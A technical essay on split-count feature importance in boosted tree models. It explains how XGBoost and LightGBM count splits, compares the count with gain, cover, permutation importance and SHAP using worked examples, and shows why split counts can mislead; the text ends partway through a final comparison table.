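# Split-count feature importance in boosted trees: what it measures and where it misleads

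## Boosted trees and how splits are counted

A boosted tree model predicts by adding up the outputs of many small decision trees, each of which compares one input at a time with a fixed number. An input's split count is the number of these comparisons that use it, which measures how heavily the model uses that input. People train such models mostly on tables with one row per example and one column per input. Such a column is usually called a feature, and a score for how much a model depends on it is called a feature importance.

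A model with hundreds of trees is too big to read, so most users look at a ranked list of features instead. The popular libraries can produce this list in one line of code, and some of their functions rank by split count by default. Users need to know how training builds the trees and what goes into the count to judge how far to trust that ranking.

### Trees and boosting

A decision tree is a set of yes-or-no tests. Every input starts at the top test, such as "is the outdoor temperature below 6 °C?". It goes left if the answer is yes and right if the answer is no, and reaches either another test or a leaf. Each test is a split, and the number in it (6 in this case) is the threshold. Each leaf holds a number, called the leaf value, which is the tree's output for every input that reaches that leaf. A tree with one split and two leaves is a decision stump.

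One small tree rarely predicts well. Finding the best set of trees all at once is computationally hopeless, so boosting adds them one at a time and leaves the earlier ones alone, as XGBoost's *Introduction to Boosted Trees* explains (XGBoost is a widely used open-source library for these models). Each new tree fits whatever the current ensemble still gets wrong. With squared error as the loss, that means fitting the residuals: the true values minus the current predictions. For other losses the gradient of the loss plays the same part. In symbols, the ensemble after $k$ trees is

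$$F_k(x) = F_{k-1}(x) + \eta\, h_k(x)$$

where $h_k$ is the new tree and $\eta$ is the shrinkage, a factor below one that many people call the learning rate. Because of shrinkage, each tree corrects only part of the remaining error and leaves the rest to later trees. A teaching note from Chalmers, the Swedish technical university, recommends tuning it to reduce overfitting and gives 0.1 as the default in the library scikit-learn. LightGBM, Microsoft's boosting library, has the same default.

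Training picks the splits within each tree greedily. For each feature, XGBoost sorts the examples by value and scans them in order, scoring every possible threshold. It keeps the split that lowers the loss most across all features, then repeats the search on each side.

An invented example is small enough to work through by hand. A heating company wants to predict a building's daily heat demand, and has records of eight days:

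| Day | Temperature (°C) | Wind (m/s) | Weekend | Heat demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 2 | no | 52 |
| 2 | 0 | 8 | no | 76 |
| 3 | 4 | 2 | no | 44 |
| 4 | 4 | 8 | yes | 68 |
| 5 | 8 | 2 | no | 20 |
| 6 | 8 | 8 | no | 20 |
| 7 | 12 | 2 | yes | 20 |
| 8 | 12 | 8 | no | 20 |

The ensemble starts from a constant, the mean demand of 40. That leaves residuals of 12, 36, 4 and 28 on the four cold days and −20 on each of the warm ones. With shrinkage at 0.5 and at most two tests in a row, boosting produces these three trees:

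```
Tree 1:  temperature < 6?
           yes: wind < 5?          yes: 8    no: 32
           no:  -20
Tree 2:  temperature < 6?
           yes: wind < 5?          yes: 4    no: 16
           no:  -10
Tree 3:  temperature < 2?
           yes: wind < 5?          yes: 6    no: 12
           no:  temperature < 6?   yes: 1    no: -5
```

Day 2 was cold and windy, with a true demand of 76. Its prediction starts at 40, and the first tree adds half of 32, which makes 56. The second tree adds half of 16 and the third half of 12, so the prediction ends at 70. The second tree has the same tests as the first and is there only because shrinkage halved the first tree's contribution, but it still adds two splits to the total.

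### Counting the splits

Each of the seven tests in these trees uses only one feature. Such splits are coordinate-aligned, meaning that on a plot of temperature against wind, each cut runs parallel to an axis. This lets us count splits by feature, since each split belongs to exactly one.

Other kinds of tree, such as "oblique" trees, lack this property. A split in an oblique tree can test a weighted combination of features, such as whether temperature minus half the wind speed is below 3, and it is unclear whether that split should count for temperature, wind speed, or a fraction of each. The oblique trees in the NeuroData software have a setting for how many features a split combines on average, and setting it to 1 gives the traditional tree. However, according to XGBoost's tutorial, the traditional approach of considering one feature at a time makes training fail in some edge cases.

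For an ensemble of $K$ trees, write $I_k$ for the set of internal nodes of tree $k$, meaning the nodes that hold a test, and $f(v)$ for the feature that node $v$ tests. The split count of feature $j$ is

$$c_j = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \sum_{v \in I_k} \mathbf{1}[f(v) = j]$$

where the bracket contributes 1 if the node tests feature $j$ and 0 if it does not. The split share is that count divided by the number of splits in the whole ensemble:

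$$s_j = \frac{c_j}{\sum_l c_l}$$

In the heating example, temperature has one split in the first tree, one in the second and two in the third, so its count is 4. Wind has one split in each tree, so its count is 3. The weekend column is never used, so its count is 0. The shares are 4/7 (57%), 3/7 (43%) and zero. Thresholds don't affect the count. The splits temperature < 2 and temperature < 6 both count toward temperature, and the two identical splits at 6 °C in the first and second trees count separately.

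Real counts are much higher. LightGBM's scikit-learn interface trains 100 trees by default, with up to 31 leaves each. A tree with 31 leaves has 30 splits, so an ordinary two-class model can have 3,000 splits. A count of 200 therefore means little until it is divided by the total. Models that choose among more than two classes usually grow separate trees for each class, and a plain count combines the splits from all of them. The R version of XGBoost lets the user restrict the calculation to certain trees. Its *Feature importance* manual page gives an example with three classes and five rounds of boosting, and selects every third tree to get the importances for one class.

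### Gain and cover

The libraries offer two other scores from the same trees. A split's gain is how much it reduces the training loss. A feature's total gain is the sum of the gains of all its splits.

The cover of a split is the number of training examples that reach it. XGBoost instead sums the second derivatives of the loss over those examples, which gives the same number for squared error.

XGBoost's formula for gain, which AMD's *Exploring XGBoost*, a tutorial from the chipmaker, derives in full, rests on a score for any group of examples:

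$$S = \frac{G^2}{H+\lambda}$$

$G$ and $H$ are the sums of the first and second derivatives of the loss over the examples in the group. The gain of a split compares the scores of the two sides with the score of the undivided group:

$$\text{Gain} = \frac{S_{\text{left}} + S_{\text{right}} - S_{\text{whole}}}{2} - \gamma$$

The constant $\lambda$ penalises large leaf values, and $\gamma$ penalises each extra leaf by a fixed amount. If the loss is half the squared error, an example's first derivative is the negative of its residual, and its second derivative is 1.

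At the first split of the first tree, the residuals add up to 80 for the four cold days and −80 for the four warm days. With both penalties set to zero, the gain is ½ × (80²/4 + 80²/4 − 0²/8) = 1,600. Replacing each residual with its distance from the average on its side of the split cuts the sum of squares from 3,840 to 640, and half of that drop is 1,600, which matches the gain. The calculation uses leaf values before shrinkage. The cover is 8 because all eight days pass through the top of the tree.

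The same arithmetic for all seven splits gives:

| Tree | Test | Cover | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | temperature < 6 | 8 | 1,600 |
| 1 | wind < 5 | 4 | 288 |
| 2 | temperature < 6 | 8 | 400 |
| 2 | wind < 5 | 4 | 72 |
| 3 | temperature < 2 | 8 | 108 |
| 3 | wind < 5 | 2 | 9 |
| 3 | temperature < 6 | 6 | 24 |

Temperature has a total gain of 2,132 and wind has 369, or 85% and 15% of the total, compared with 57% and 43% of the splits. Both measures put temperature first, but wind is much further behind by gain than by count. The last wind split has a gain of only 9 and affects two of the eight days, yet it adds as much to the count as the split that produced most of the gain.

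### What the libraries report

Libraries use different names for the split count. XGBoost's Python package calls it "weight", which is confusing because it is unrelated to the leaf values (written as *w* in XGBoost's tutorial) and because the same option returns coefficients for XGBoost's linear models. XGBoost's R package calls it "Frequency" and gives it as a percentage, so it is the split share rather than the count. LightGBM calls it "split".

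Older XGBoost charts use a fourth name for the split count. In *xgboost.plotting Namespace Reference*, a copy of the documentation hosted by the health-software company Medial EarlySign, the plotting function ranks features by "weight" and labels the axis "F score". This is unrelated to the F1 score, which combines a classifier's precision and recall. The tests in XGBoost's development code now check for the label "Importance score", though the `get_fscore` method remains.

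The defaults differ too, even within one library:

| Function | Default measure |
|---|---|
| XGBoost, Python: `get_score` | split count |
| XGBoost, Python: `plot_importance` | split count |
| XGBoost, Python: `feature_importances_` | average gain per split |
| XGBoost, R: `xgb.importance` | gain, cover and split share together |
| XGBoost, R: `xgb.plot.importance` | share of total gain |
| LightGBM, Python: `feature_importances_` | split count |
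| LightGBM, Python: `plot_importance` | the model's own setting, otherwise split count |

The June 2026 manual of XGBoost (2026) confirms the default for `get_score`. It lists the five available measures for `feature_importances_` but doesn't name a default. An older copy of XGBoost's source code and MLJAR's tutorial *Xgboost Feature Importance Computed in 3 Ways with Python* both give that default as "gain". The R plotting default comes from the reference page for XGBoost's plotting functions, where users must specify "Frequency" to get the count.

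Two colleagues can load the same XGBoost model in Python with default settings and get different rankings because one calls `get_score` and the other reads `feature_importances_`. On the heating model, `get_score` returns 4 for temperature and 3 for wind, while `feature_importances_` gives scores proportional to their average gains of 533 and 123. `get_score` also omits features that no split uses, so it has no entry for the weekend. Anyone who averages `get_score` results over several models has to add the missing features back with a score of zero.

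Libraries also define "gain" differently, so asking for it everywhere does not fully fix this. In XGBoost's `get_score`, "gain" is the average over a feature's splits and "total_gain" is the sum. LightGBM's "gain" is the sum. A feature with two very useful splits can rank above one with fifty modest splits by average gain but below it by total gain. The explanation tool ELI5 accepts "weight" as a synonym for "split" for LightGBM models, but its default is average gain.

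### Where the measures come from, and who still counts

Gain is the older idea. Lundberg, Erion and Lee (2018), in *Consistent Individualized Feature Attribution for Tree Ensembles*, trace it to the 1984 book on classification and regression trees by Leo Breiman and colleagues. *Parallel gradient boosting for flexible estimation of conditional distributions* (2026) also cites chapter 5 of that book for it. Jerome Friedman's 2001 paper on gradient boosting, "Greedy Function Approximation", gives a version for boosted ensembles that uses the improvement in squared error. Lyashevska (2017) cited equations 44 and 45 of that paper in *impurity criterion in gradient boosted regression trees*, a post to the scikit-learn mailing list asking why R's gbm package and scikit-learn produced such different importance plots for apparently similar models.

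Counting is the simpler alternative because it needs only the list of tests. XGBoost's text export omits the split statistics unless the user requests them, but the splits can still be counted. Lundberg and colleagues explain the case for counting: training chooses the most informative split each time, so a feature that is chosen often is probably informative. This is reasonable, but "most informative" only means better than the other splits available at that point, and late in training all of them may be nearly worthless. Lundberg and colleagues also call the motivation for gain largely heuristic. They compare both measures with permutation importance and SHAP values, which are based on the model's outputs instead of its structure.

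Split counts are still used in applied work. *What Is Missing in Surgical Risk Stratification and Outcome Prediction* (2026), a review of machine learning for surgery, mentions a study that ranked features by how often XGBoost split on them. The review classifies this as "impurity-based" importance, along with a study that summed the reductions in impurity (a measure of how mixed the labels in a node are). This classification is wrong because a split count doesn't measure those reductions.

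Zdravković (2025), in *On the Global Feature Importance for Interpretable and Trustworthy Heat Demand Forecasting*, reports all three scores for a model of 100 XGBoost trees that forecasts hourly demand at one substation of a district heating system, using data from four heating seasons. The outdoor temperature at the substation ranks first by count. The energy delivered at the same hour the day before ranks first by gain, by a wide margin, and the previous day's temperature at that hour ranks first by cover. Zdravković argues that these results match common sense and are therefore a reason to trust the model. They do match it, but almost any temperature or recent-demand feature would have looked just as sensible at the top of the list.

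## What determines a feature's split count

Training settings can change a feature's split count as much as the feature itself does. This is easiest to see when the features are all informative and independent of each other, and the trees are as simple as possible.

### Stumps and steps

In an ensemble of decision stumps, each tree tests one feature, once. Andriushchenko and Hein (2019), in *Provably Robust Boosted Decision Stumps and Trees against Adversarial Attacks*, group the stumps by the feature they test, which turns the whole model into a sum with one term per feature:

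$$F(x) = \sum_j g_j(x_j), \qquad g_j(x_j) = \sum_{s \in S_j} \left( w_l^{(s)} + w_r^{(s)}\, \mathbf{1}[x_j \ge b_s] \right)$$

Here $S_j$ is the set of stumps that test feature $j$, $b_s$ is the threshold of stump $s$, and $w_l$ and $w_r$ are its outputs below and above that threshold. Each $g_j$ is a step function that can jump only at the thresholds. The size of $S_j$ is the feature's split count $c_j$, so $g_j$ has at most $c_j$ jumps and $c_j + 1$ flat pieces. It can have fewer because stumps with the same threshold produce a single jump.

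The number of thresholds an effect needs depends on its shape as well as its range. If a feature's true effect is a straight line of slope 1 over the range 0 to 1, and the model has to match it to within 0.05, each flat piece can cover a rise of at most 0.1. The line therefore takes ten pieces and nine thresholds. An effect that climbs from 0 to 1 and then falls back to 0 takes 18 thresholds, although its range is the same. A yes/no feature takes one threshold, whether a yes adds 1 to the prediction or 1,000.

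The count therefore depends more on how complex an effect is than on how large it is. A large, simple effect can have a very low count. Size does matter for gradual effects if the tolerance stays fixed. For example, a line of slope 10 would need 99 thresholds.

Rents in Dakar may be a real example of this. Diallo (2026), in *Predicting Residential Rents in Dakar Using Machine Learning*, trained XGBoost on 1,507 rental listings and replaced each neighbourhood's name with a number based on its median rent. This location feature ranked sixth by average gain per split, with 3.4% of the total, while a yes/no feature for a sea view ranked fourth, with 7.7%. By average absolute SHAP value (a SHAP value is a feature's contribution to one prediction), location rose to second and the sea view fell to sixth. Diallo's explanation is that location can appear in many splits with small gains, while the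 sea view appears in a few with large gains. That fits the step-function picture well, but it remains a guess because Diallo reports no split counts.

Boosting also places its thresholds less efficiently than the nine-threshold calculation assumes, because it picks them one at a time and never moves them. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, calculate that the best single split of a normally distributed feature captures 2/π of its variance, or about 64%. If the feature's effect is linear, later trees have to fit the other 36% gradually, whereas a single stump with a learning rate of 1 captures the whole effect of a yes/no feature.

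### How shrinkage multiplies splits

In practice stumps don't act at full strength, because shrinkage cuts each tree's output. Even a yes/no feature then needs many splits.

Take squared error as the loss, and a feature that is yes for half of the examples and no for the other half. Call its effect $b$, the gap between the average outcomes of the two halves. With shrinkage $\eta$, the first stump closes a fraction $\eta$ of the gap and leaves $b(1-\eta)$. After $m$ stumps on this feature the remaining gap is

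$$b_m = b(1-\eta)^m$$

With $n$ training examples, the gain of the next stump on the feature is $n b_m^2/8$. (The first split in the heating example had a gap of 40 over eight days, which gives the same 1,600 as before.) Greedy training therefore always picks the feature with the largest remaining gap. If it stops once every gap has fallen below some cutoff $t$, the feature ends up with about

$$m \approx \frac{\ln(b/t)}{-\ln(1-\eta)}$$

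splits. XGBoost's fixed penalty per leaf, $\gamma$, works as a cutoff of this kind, since a split with too little gain no longer pays for itself.

With shrinkage of 0.1 and a cutoff of 0.1, an effect of 8 gets 42 splits and an effect of 1 gets 22. The first feature explains 64 times as much variance as the second but has less than twice as many splits. It accounts for 98% of the total gain but only 66% of the splits. The split count grows with the logarithm of the effect, so doubling an effect always adds six or seven splits, whether it goes from 1 to 2 or from 100 to 200.

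Ehrlinger and Ishwaran (2012), in *Characterizing L2Boosting*, prove the same decay for boosting with straight lines instead of stumps. A balanced yes/no feature takes only two values, so a line and a stump fit it identically and their results carry over. They also derive how long boosting stays on one feature before another takes over. For uncorrelated features the answer is

$$\left\lfloor 1 + \frac{\ln d}{\ln(1-\eta)} \right\rfloor$$

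where $d$ is the smaller effect divided by the larger and the brackets mean rounding down. For effects of 8 and 1 that is 20 steps.

After that the two gaps are nearly equal. A step on either feature pushes its gap below the other's, so training alternates between them. Ehrlinger and Ishwaran call this cycling and show that it happens whenever shrinkage is strong enough. They ran the method on data from 442 diabetes patients, with each step multiplied by 0.005. It took 14 steps in a row on the first variable and then switched variables at almost every step. With three or more features, the order becomes irregular.

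The derivation assumes that the features are exactly balanced and uncorrelated in the training data, that their effects add up, and that there is no noise, no penalty on leaf values and no random sampling of rows or columns. Some of these assumptions are easy to relax. If a feature is yes for a fraction $p$ of the examples, its gain is $n\,p(1-p)\,b_m^2/2$. An effect of 8 that applies to only 1% of examples therefore has the same gain as a balanced effect of about 1.6, and gets 27 splits instead of 42. A penalty on leaf values makes every step smaller, like stronger shrinkage. Noise is harder to account for, because once the real gaps are as small as the accidental ones, irrelevant features start to get splits too.

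### Adding more trees

Suppose training ignores the cutoff and simply runs for a set number of trees, as it usually does. With the same two effects and shrinkage of 0.1, the counts are:

| Trees | Splits, effect 8 | Splits, effect 1 | Split share of the larger effect | Its share of total gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 20 | 0 | 100% | 100% |
| 40 | 30 | 10 | 75% | 99% |
| 64 | 42 | 22 | 66% | 98% |
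| 100 | 60 | 40 | 60% | 98% |
| 200 | 110 | 90 | 55% | 98% |

The feature with the larger effect gains a lead of 20 splits, and the lead never grows beyond that. Its share of splits therefore drifts towards one half as trees are added, while its share of gain hardly changes. The data are the same in every row, and the predictions barely change after the first hundred trees.

The effect of shrinkage on split counts depends on the number of trees. Halving shrinkage to 0.05 and training to the same cutoff gives 86 splits for the feature with the larger effect and 45 for the other, almost the same shares as before. Halving it and stopping at 64 trees gives 52 and 12, which raises the first feature's share from 66% to 81%. Two models may therefore differ in split share only because one trained for longer.

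Published measurements of how count and gain rankings diverge as trees are added are hard to find. The nearest evidence comes from Bayesian additive regression trees (BART), a related model that also sums many small trees but keeps revising all of them and draws many versions of the ensemble. BART users rank features by "inclusion proportion", the split share averaged over those versions. *Variable Selection Using Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* (2021) notes that the original BART paper recommended using few trees when ranking features, so that features have to compete for splits. With fewer trees, according to *Visualizations for Bayesian Additive Regression Trees* (2022), more informative variables replace less important ones. Boosting works differently because it never removes a split. A short boosting run favours strong features only because it ends before the weak ones are chosen.

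Late trees also seem to contribute little to the prediction. In *DART*, Rashmi and Gilad-Bachrach (2015) measured the average output of each tree in a boosted regression on CT scan data. The 100th tree's average was about 15 orders of magnitude below the first tree's without shrinkage, and about 4 orders below with shrinkage of 0.1.

These figures understate how useful late trees are. The ensemble started from zero, so its first trees also had to supply the overall mean of the outcome. Without shrinkage, the first tree supplies all of the mean, and the later averages are close to rounding error. With shrinkage of 0.1, each tree supplies a tenth of what is left of the mean, so the 100th tree supplies about 0.00003 (0.9 to the 99th power) times as much as the first. That alone accounts for a drop of more than four orders of magnitude. An ensemble that starts from the mean, as the heating example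 did, would not show this drop.

The drawings of individual trees in the same paper are better evidence. In them, late trees send most examples to leaves with values near zero and change the prediction for only a few. Each split in such a tree still adds one to a feature's count. Rashmi and Gilad-Bachrach's remedy, DART, leaves out a random subset of the existing trees when it fits each new one, then rescales the outputs. With DART, the average contribution barely falls from earlier to later trees. LightGBM and XGBoost both offer DART, and split counts from a DART model at least combine trees of similar weight.

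### Deeper trees

The same problem exists inside each tree. In the heating example, the last wind split sorted only two of the eight days. A full tree with six levels of splits has 63 splits in total. The bottom level contains 32 of them, over half the count, and each divides only about 3% of the examples on average.

This can reverse a ranking. Take the effects of 8 and 1 again, but let each tree make two tests in a row. The first tree tests the stronger feature at the top. All examples on either side of that split have the same value of that feature, so both sides can only split on the weaker feature, and they do. Shrinkage then cuts both gaps by the same factor, so the next tree makes the same tests. After any number of trees, the weaker feature has exactly twice as many splits as the stronger one, though with stumps it had about half as many. A third, even weaker yes/no feature would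 get four splits per tree if the trees were one level deeper.

A feature used at the bottom of trees generally has an inflated split count, because it has to appear separately in multiple branches. The effect is weaker for continuous features, because training can split them again lower down.

Caraker and colleagues measured how much the worth of a split varies between features in trained models. They trained 50 XGBoost models on the Wisconsin breast cancer data, which has 569 samples and 30 features, and divided each feature's average absolute SHAP value by its split count. If every split were worth the same, this ratio would be the same for every feature in a model. Its coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the mean) was 0.35 for stumps, 0.60 for trees of depth 3 and 0.66 at depths 6 and 10. Many features in this dataset measure nearly the same thing, so it isn't a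 clean test for independent features. Still, the ratio varies nearly as much at depth 3, which is shallow by normal standards, as at depth 10.

Split counts depend on how the trees grow as well as how deep they are. Most algorithms complete one level before starting the next. According to LightGBM's *Features* page, LightGBM instead splits the leaf that lowers the loss most, even when the user limits the depth, which produces lopsided trees. In the two-feature example, the first trees would use each feature once if limited to three leaves, and the weaker feature twice if limited to four.

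### Leaf size and binning

A minimum leaf size mostly removes splits that divide very few examples. With 1,000 examples and at least 50 per leaf, a tree of any depth can have at most 20 leaves and 19 splits.

The minimum leaf size can also prevent the trees from splitting on a feature at all. If a yes/no feature is yes for only 30 of those 1,000 examples, any split on it would create a leaf that is too small, so its count is zero no matter how strongly a yes affects the outcome.

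Binning limits where the thresholds can go. Testing every value of a continuous feature is slow, so LightGBM first sorts the values into a modest number of bins and considers only the boundaries between them. *MorphBoost* (2025), another boosting method, is much coarser in its fast mode, which tries at most 16 thresholds for a feature with more than 64 distinct values. With 16 thresholds, a model can match the straight line to within about 0.03. That meets a tolerance of 0.05 but not one of 0.01, which takes 49 thresholds.

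Binning doesn't cap the split count, though, because training can reuse the same threshold. *Double Descent in Gradient Boosting Decision Trees via Split-Candidate Scaling* (2026) distinguishes between the candidate thresholds, which determine the regions a tree can form, and the number of boosting rounds, which determines how many updates the model makes. A run of 500 stumps produces 500 splits whether the bins are coarse or fine, as long as some split still lowers the loss. Binning does affect which features get those splits, because when a coarsely binned feature has no useful threshold left, the remaining splits go to other features.

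### Weighting splits by depth

One response to the depth problem is minimal depth, which measures where a feature first appears in a tree instead of how often it appears. The measure comes from work by Hemant Ishwaran and colleagues on random forests, whose trees are trained independently of each other. *ggRandomForests* (2016), a guide to software for plotting such forests, describes it as the depth of a feature's first split, averaged over all trees. Low values mean important features, on the assumption that splits near the top sort the most examples. A simple rule keeps every feature whose minimal depth is below the average.

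*On feature selection in double-imbalanced data settings* (2025) defines a feature's maximal subtree as the largest subtree that has the feature at its root. Formally, minimal depth is the depth of whichever such root is closest to the top of the tree. In the heating example, temperature is at the top of all three trees, so its minimal depth is 0. Wind first appears one level down in each, so its minimal depth is 1. The weekend column has no subtree, so it needs a convention, such as assigning it the depth of the whole tree.

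In the two-feature example with two tests in a row, the measures come out like this for each tree:

| Measure | Effect 8 | Effect 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Split count | 1 | 2 |
| Cover, added over splits | all examples | all examples |
| Relative total gain | 64 | 1 |
| Minimal depth | 0 | 1 |

Minimal depth ranks the features correctly, but its values would be the same if the effects were 1.1 and 1. Summing cover cancels the doubling in the number of splits at each level and produces a tie, because cover ignores how much each split reduces the loss.

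Minimal depth also works poorly for boosting. It treats the 500th tree like the first, which is reasonable for a random forest but not for a boosted ensemble. It is useless in an ensemble of stumps, where every split is at the root. Random sampling of features also distorts it, since a strong feature may first appear deep in a tree only because it wasn't available at earlier nodes. *Random Forests for time-fixed and time-dependent predictors* (2023), which presents an R package for such forests, therefore advises making every feature a candidate at every node. In its example with seven candidates, all 200 trees used serum bilirubin and age, and 199 used albumin. When counts are this close, the depth of a feature's first split is much more informative than whether the feature appears.

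*MorphBoost* combines depth with gain. It multiplies a split's contribution by 0.9 for each level below the top, so a split five levels down keeps 59% of its weight. This correction is mild, because the number of possible splits doubles at every level. *MorphBoost* also gives later trees more weight, on the grounds that they fit detailed patterns. That seems to me the wrong direction for a measure of overall importance, because late trees tend to affect few examples.

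### What a count of zero proves

Unlike higher counts, a split count of zero has an exact meaning. If no split in any tree tests a feature, changing that feature while holding the others fixed cannot send an input to a different leaf, so the prediction stays the same for every possible input, including ones unlike the training data. Shuffling the feature's values among the examples therefore cannot change the model's error, and its permutation importance is exactly zero. Its gain is also zero. *Conditional Inference Trees and Forests for Feature Selection* (2026) ranks features by the impurity their splits remove and gives zero to any feature that no split uses.

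The proof requires counting splits in every tree that contributes to the prediction, including the separate trees for each class. It also applies only to the column, and the underlying quantity may still affect the prediction through another column. Diallo's rent model has both the number of bedrooms and its square as features. These are interchangeable for a tree, since any threshold on one matches a threshold on the other. A model could therefore never split on the bedroom column and still depend heavily on the number of bedrooms. Diallo's model also has a luxury score that includes the swimming pool and the sea view, so a split count of zero for the pool column wouldn't mean that pools have no effect on the predicted rent.

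A feature with a split count of zero may still be related to the outcome. Training may have stopped before any tree split on it, as in the first row of the table of tree numbers, where a feature with a real effect has no splits after 20 trees. Or the minimum leaf size may have prevented splits on it.

A feature can have a positive count without being informative. *Unbiased Gradient Boosting Decision Tree with Unbiased Feature Importance* (2023) shows that the measured gain of a split is never negative, and that even a random split on a feature independent of the outcome almost always has a gain above zero. Training can therefore split on pure noise. Splits on the same feature can also cancel out across trees, leaving a positive count for a feature that has no effect on any prediction.

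## The same predictions with different split counts

Splits that cancel out are one way for models with the same predictions to have different split counts. There are many others, because trees with quite different structures can give the same output for every input.

### One function, three trees

Lundberg and colleagues use a toy model of disease risk with two yes/no features, fever and cough. The output is 80 for a person with both symptoms and 0 for everyone else. Here are three trees that compute it:

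```
Fever first:  fever?
                no:   cough?   no: 0    yes: 0
                yes:  cough?   no: 0    yes: 80
Cough first:  cough?
                no:   fever?   no: 0    yes: 0
                yes:  fever?   no: 0    yes: 80
Short:        fever?
                no:   0
                yes:  cough?   no: 0    yes: 80
```

The first tree splits once on fever and twice on cough, the second splits twice on fever and once on cough, and the third splits once on each. Swapping the two columns would not change any prediction, so the function depends on both symptoms in the same way. But a ranking by split count would put cough first in the first tree, put fever first in the second, and tie them in the third.

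Training could produce any of the three. If the four combinations of symptoms are equally common, fever and cough tie for the top split, and the software has to break the tie. The split under "no" in the longer trees is idle because both of its leaves have the same value. Its gain would be zero on noiseless data, but noise usually makes it slightly positive, so trained trees can contain idle splits unless a penalty such as $\gamma$ keeps them out.

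An ensemble can be rewritten in more ways than a single tree. Two stumps that test the same feature at the same threshold are equivalent to one stump whose outputs are the sums of theirs. The 64 stumps in the earlier run, which used two yes/no features, can therefore be merged into two, which changes the split shares from 66% and 34% to 50% each. Replacing a stump with a hundred copies that each have a hundredth of its output also leaves the predictions unchanged. A feature's split count can therefore be made arbitrarily high without changing the predictions.

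Deeper trees merge too if all their tests match, as they do in the first two trees of the heating example. The combined tree has leaf values of 12, 48 and −30. Temperature's count drops from 4 to 3 and wind's from 3 to 2, while every forecast stays the same.

### How many trees a boosted model can lose

In *Free Lunch in the Forest*, Emine, Forel and colleagues (2024) measured how much of this kind of redundancy trained models contain. They looked for a small subset of the existing trees that, with new weights, predicts the same class as the full ensemble for every possible input. They call this functionally identical pruning.

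The method alternates between two steps. The first picks a small reweighted set of trees that agrees with the original on a finite list of inputs. The second searches the entire input space for a point where the two models disagree, and adds any such point to the list. The procedure stops when the search proves that no disagreement exists. Averaged over 11 datasets, these are the shares of trees that remained:

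| Library | Depth | 50 trees | 100 trees | 200 trees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| XGBoost | 1 | 33% | 26% | 19% |
| XGBoost | 3 | 77% | 72% | 64% |
| LightGBM | 1 | 35% | 27% | 20% |
| LightGBM | 3 | 77% | 73% | 67% |
| scikit-learn | 1 | 35% | 28% | 21% |
| scikit-learn | 3 | 80% | 74% | 68% |

An XGBoost model with 200 stumps therefore needs about 38 of them, and one with 200 trees of depth 3 needs about 127. These figures overstate the number needed because they come from a fast approximation. On COMPAS, a dataset for predicting whether defendants will reoffend, the approximation reduced a model of 50 depth-3 XGBoost trees to 25 trees, and the slower exact method reduced it to 14.

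The results for AdaBoost, an older boosting method in which trees cast weighted votes, look a lot like the merging of stumps. On COMPAS, the pruned ensemble has 13 stumps whether the original had 50 or 1,000. On FICO, a credit dataset, it has 18 for every original size from 100 to 1,000. Both datasets contain only yes/no features, 12 in COMPAS and 17 in FICO, so the pruned size is one more than the number of features. My guess is that the pruned ensemble has one stump per feature plus one that shifts every score by a constant. An original ensemble of 1,000 stumps on COMPAS splits on each feature 83 times on average, and nearly all of those splits are repeats.

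"Identical" here means that the pruned model predicts the same class. Its scores or probabilities may differ, whereas the three fever trees predict the same number. Emine and colleagues also count trees, not the splits on each feature, so their results don't show how much a feature ranking would change. The pruned model's split counts wouldn't be the "true" ones either, because which trees survive is partly arbitrary. In one FICO ensemble of 200 trees, pruning raised the weight of tree 180 from about 30 to about 1,300, because that tree could replace earlier ones.

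Akkerman, Guyard and colleagues (2026), in *PACE*, generate new trees before pruning and let the user require agreement only where the original model is reasonably confident. Their main experiments use random forests, so they are only indirect evidence about boosting. For a forest of 100 trees on FICO, full agreement required 58 trees, but agreement wherever the winning class led by more than 0.1 required 3. In most of their experiments with this looser requirement, every tree in the final model was new, so a model can make nearly the same classifications with none of the original splits.

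### When a feature matters more and its count falls

Lundberg and colleagues also make the stronger claim that a feature's split count can fall when the model relies on it more. They call a measure consistent if changing a model to give a feature a larger effect never lowers that feature's score.

Their Model A is the fever-first tree. Model B is the same function with an extra 10 whenever cough is present. Cough now moves the output by 90 in people with fever and by 10 in people without, up from 80 and 0. It is also the more informative feature on its own, so training puts it at the top:

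```
Model B:  cough?
            no:   fever?   no: 0     yes: 0
            yes:  fever?   no: 10    yes: 90
```

Cough's count falls from 2 to 1 although it matters more, and fever's count rises from 1 to 2 although its effect hasn't changed.

Gain has the same problem. In *Consistent feature attribution for tree ensembles*, an earlier version of the argument, Lundberg and Lee (2017) measure gain as the fall in mean squared error. They assume that each of the four leaves contains the same number of training examples and that every label equals the value of its leaf. In Model A, always predicting the mean of 20 gives an error of 1,200. The fever split lowers it to 800 and the cough splits lower it to zero, so fever's gain is 400 and cough's is 800. In Model B, the mean is 25 and the error starts at 1,425. The cough split lowers it to 800 and the fever splits lower it to zero, so cough's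 gain is 625 and fever's is 800.

Cough's gain drops from 800 to 625. In both models, most of the effect comes from having both symptoms together, and the gain measure assigns most of that effect to whichever feature the tree tests second.

Permutation importance depends on a model's output, not its tree structure. It measures how much the model's error rises when one feature's values are shuffled among the examples. If we shuffle cough, each person gets a randomly chosen person's value, which differs from their own half the time. In Model A, a wrong cough value changes the output by 80 for the half of people with fever and by nothing for the rest. The mean squared error therefore rises from zero to ½ × ½ × 80² = 1,600 on average. Fever has the same score by symmetry. In Model B, fever's score is still 1,600, but cough's rises to ½ × (½ × 90² + ½ × 10²) = 2,050.

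SHAP values divide up a single prediction. They apply the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for sharing a joint payoff among players. Write $v(S)$ for the model's expected output given only the values of the features in the set $S$. With $M$ features in a set $N$, feature $i$ receives

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(M-|S|-1)!}{M!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

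This is the average change in expected output when we learn feature $i$, over all orders in which we could learn the features. Take a person with both symptoms in Model B. The expected output is 25 if we know nothing, 45 if we know only about the fever, 50 if we know only about the cough, and 90 if we know both. If we learn the fever first, fever gets 20 and cough gets 45. If we learn the cough first, cough gets 25 and fever gets 40. The averages are 30 for fever and 35 for cough, which add up to 65, the full rise from 25 to 90. In Model A, both features get 30.

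To rank features across a dataset, people usually average the absolute SHAP values over all examples. The four measures then compare as follows:

| Measure | Model A: fever | Model A: cough | Model B: fever | Model B: cough |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split count | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Total gain | 400 | 800 | 800 | 625 |
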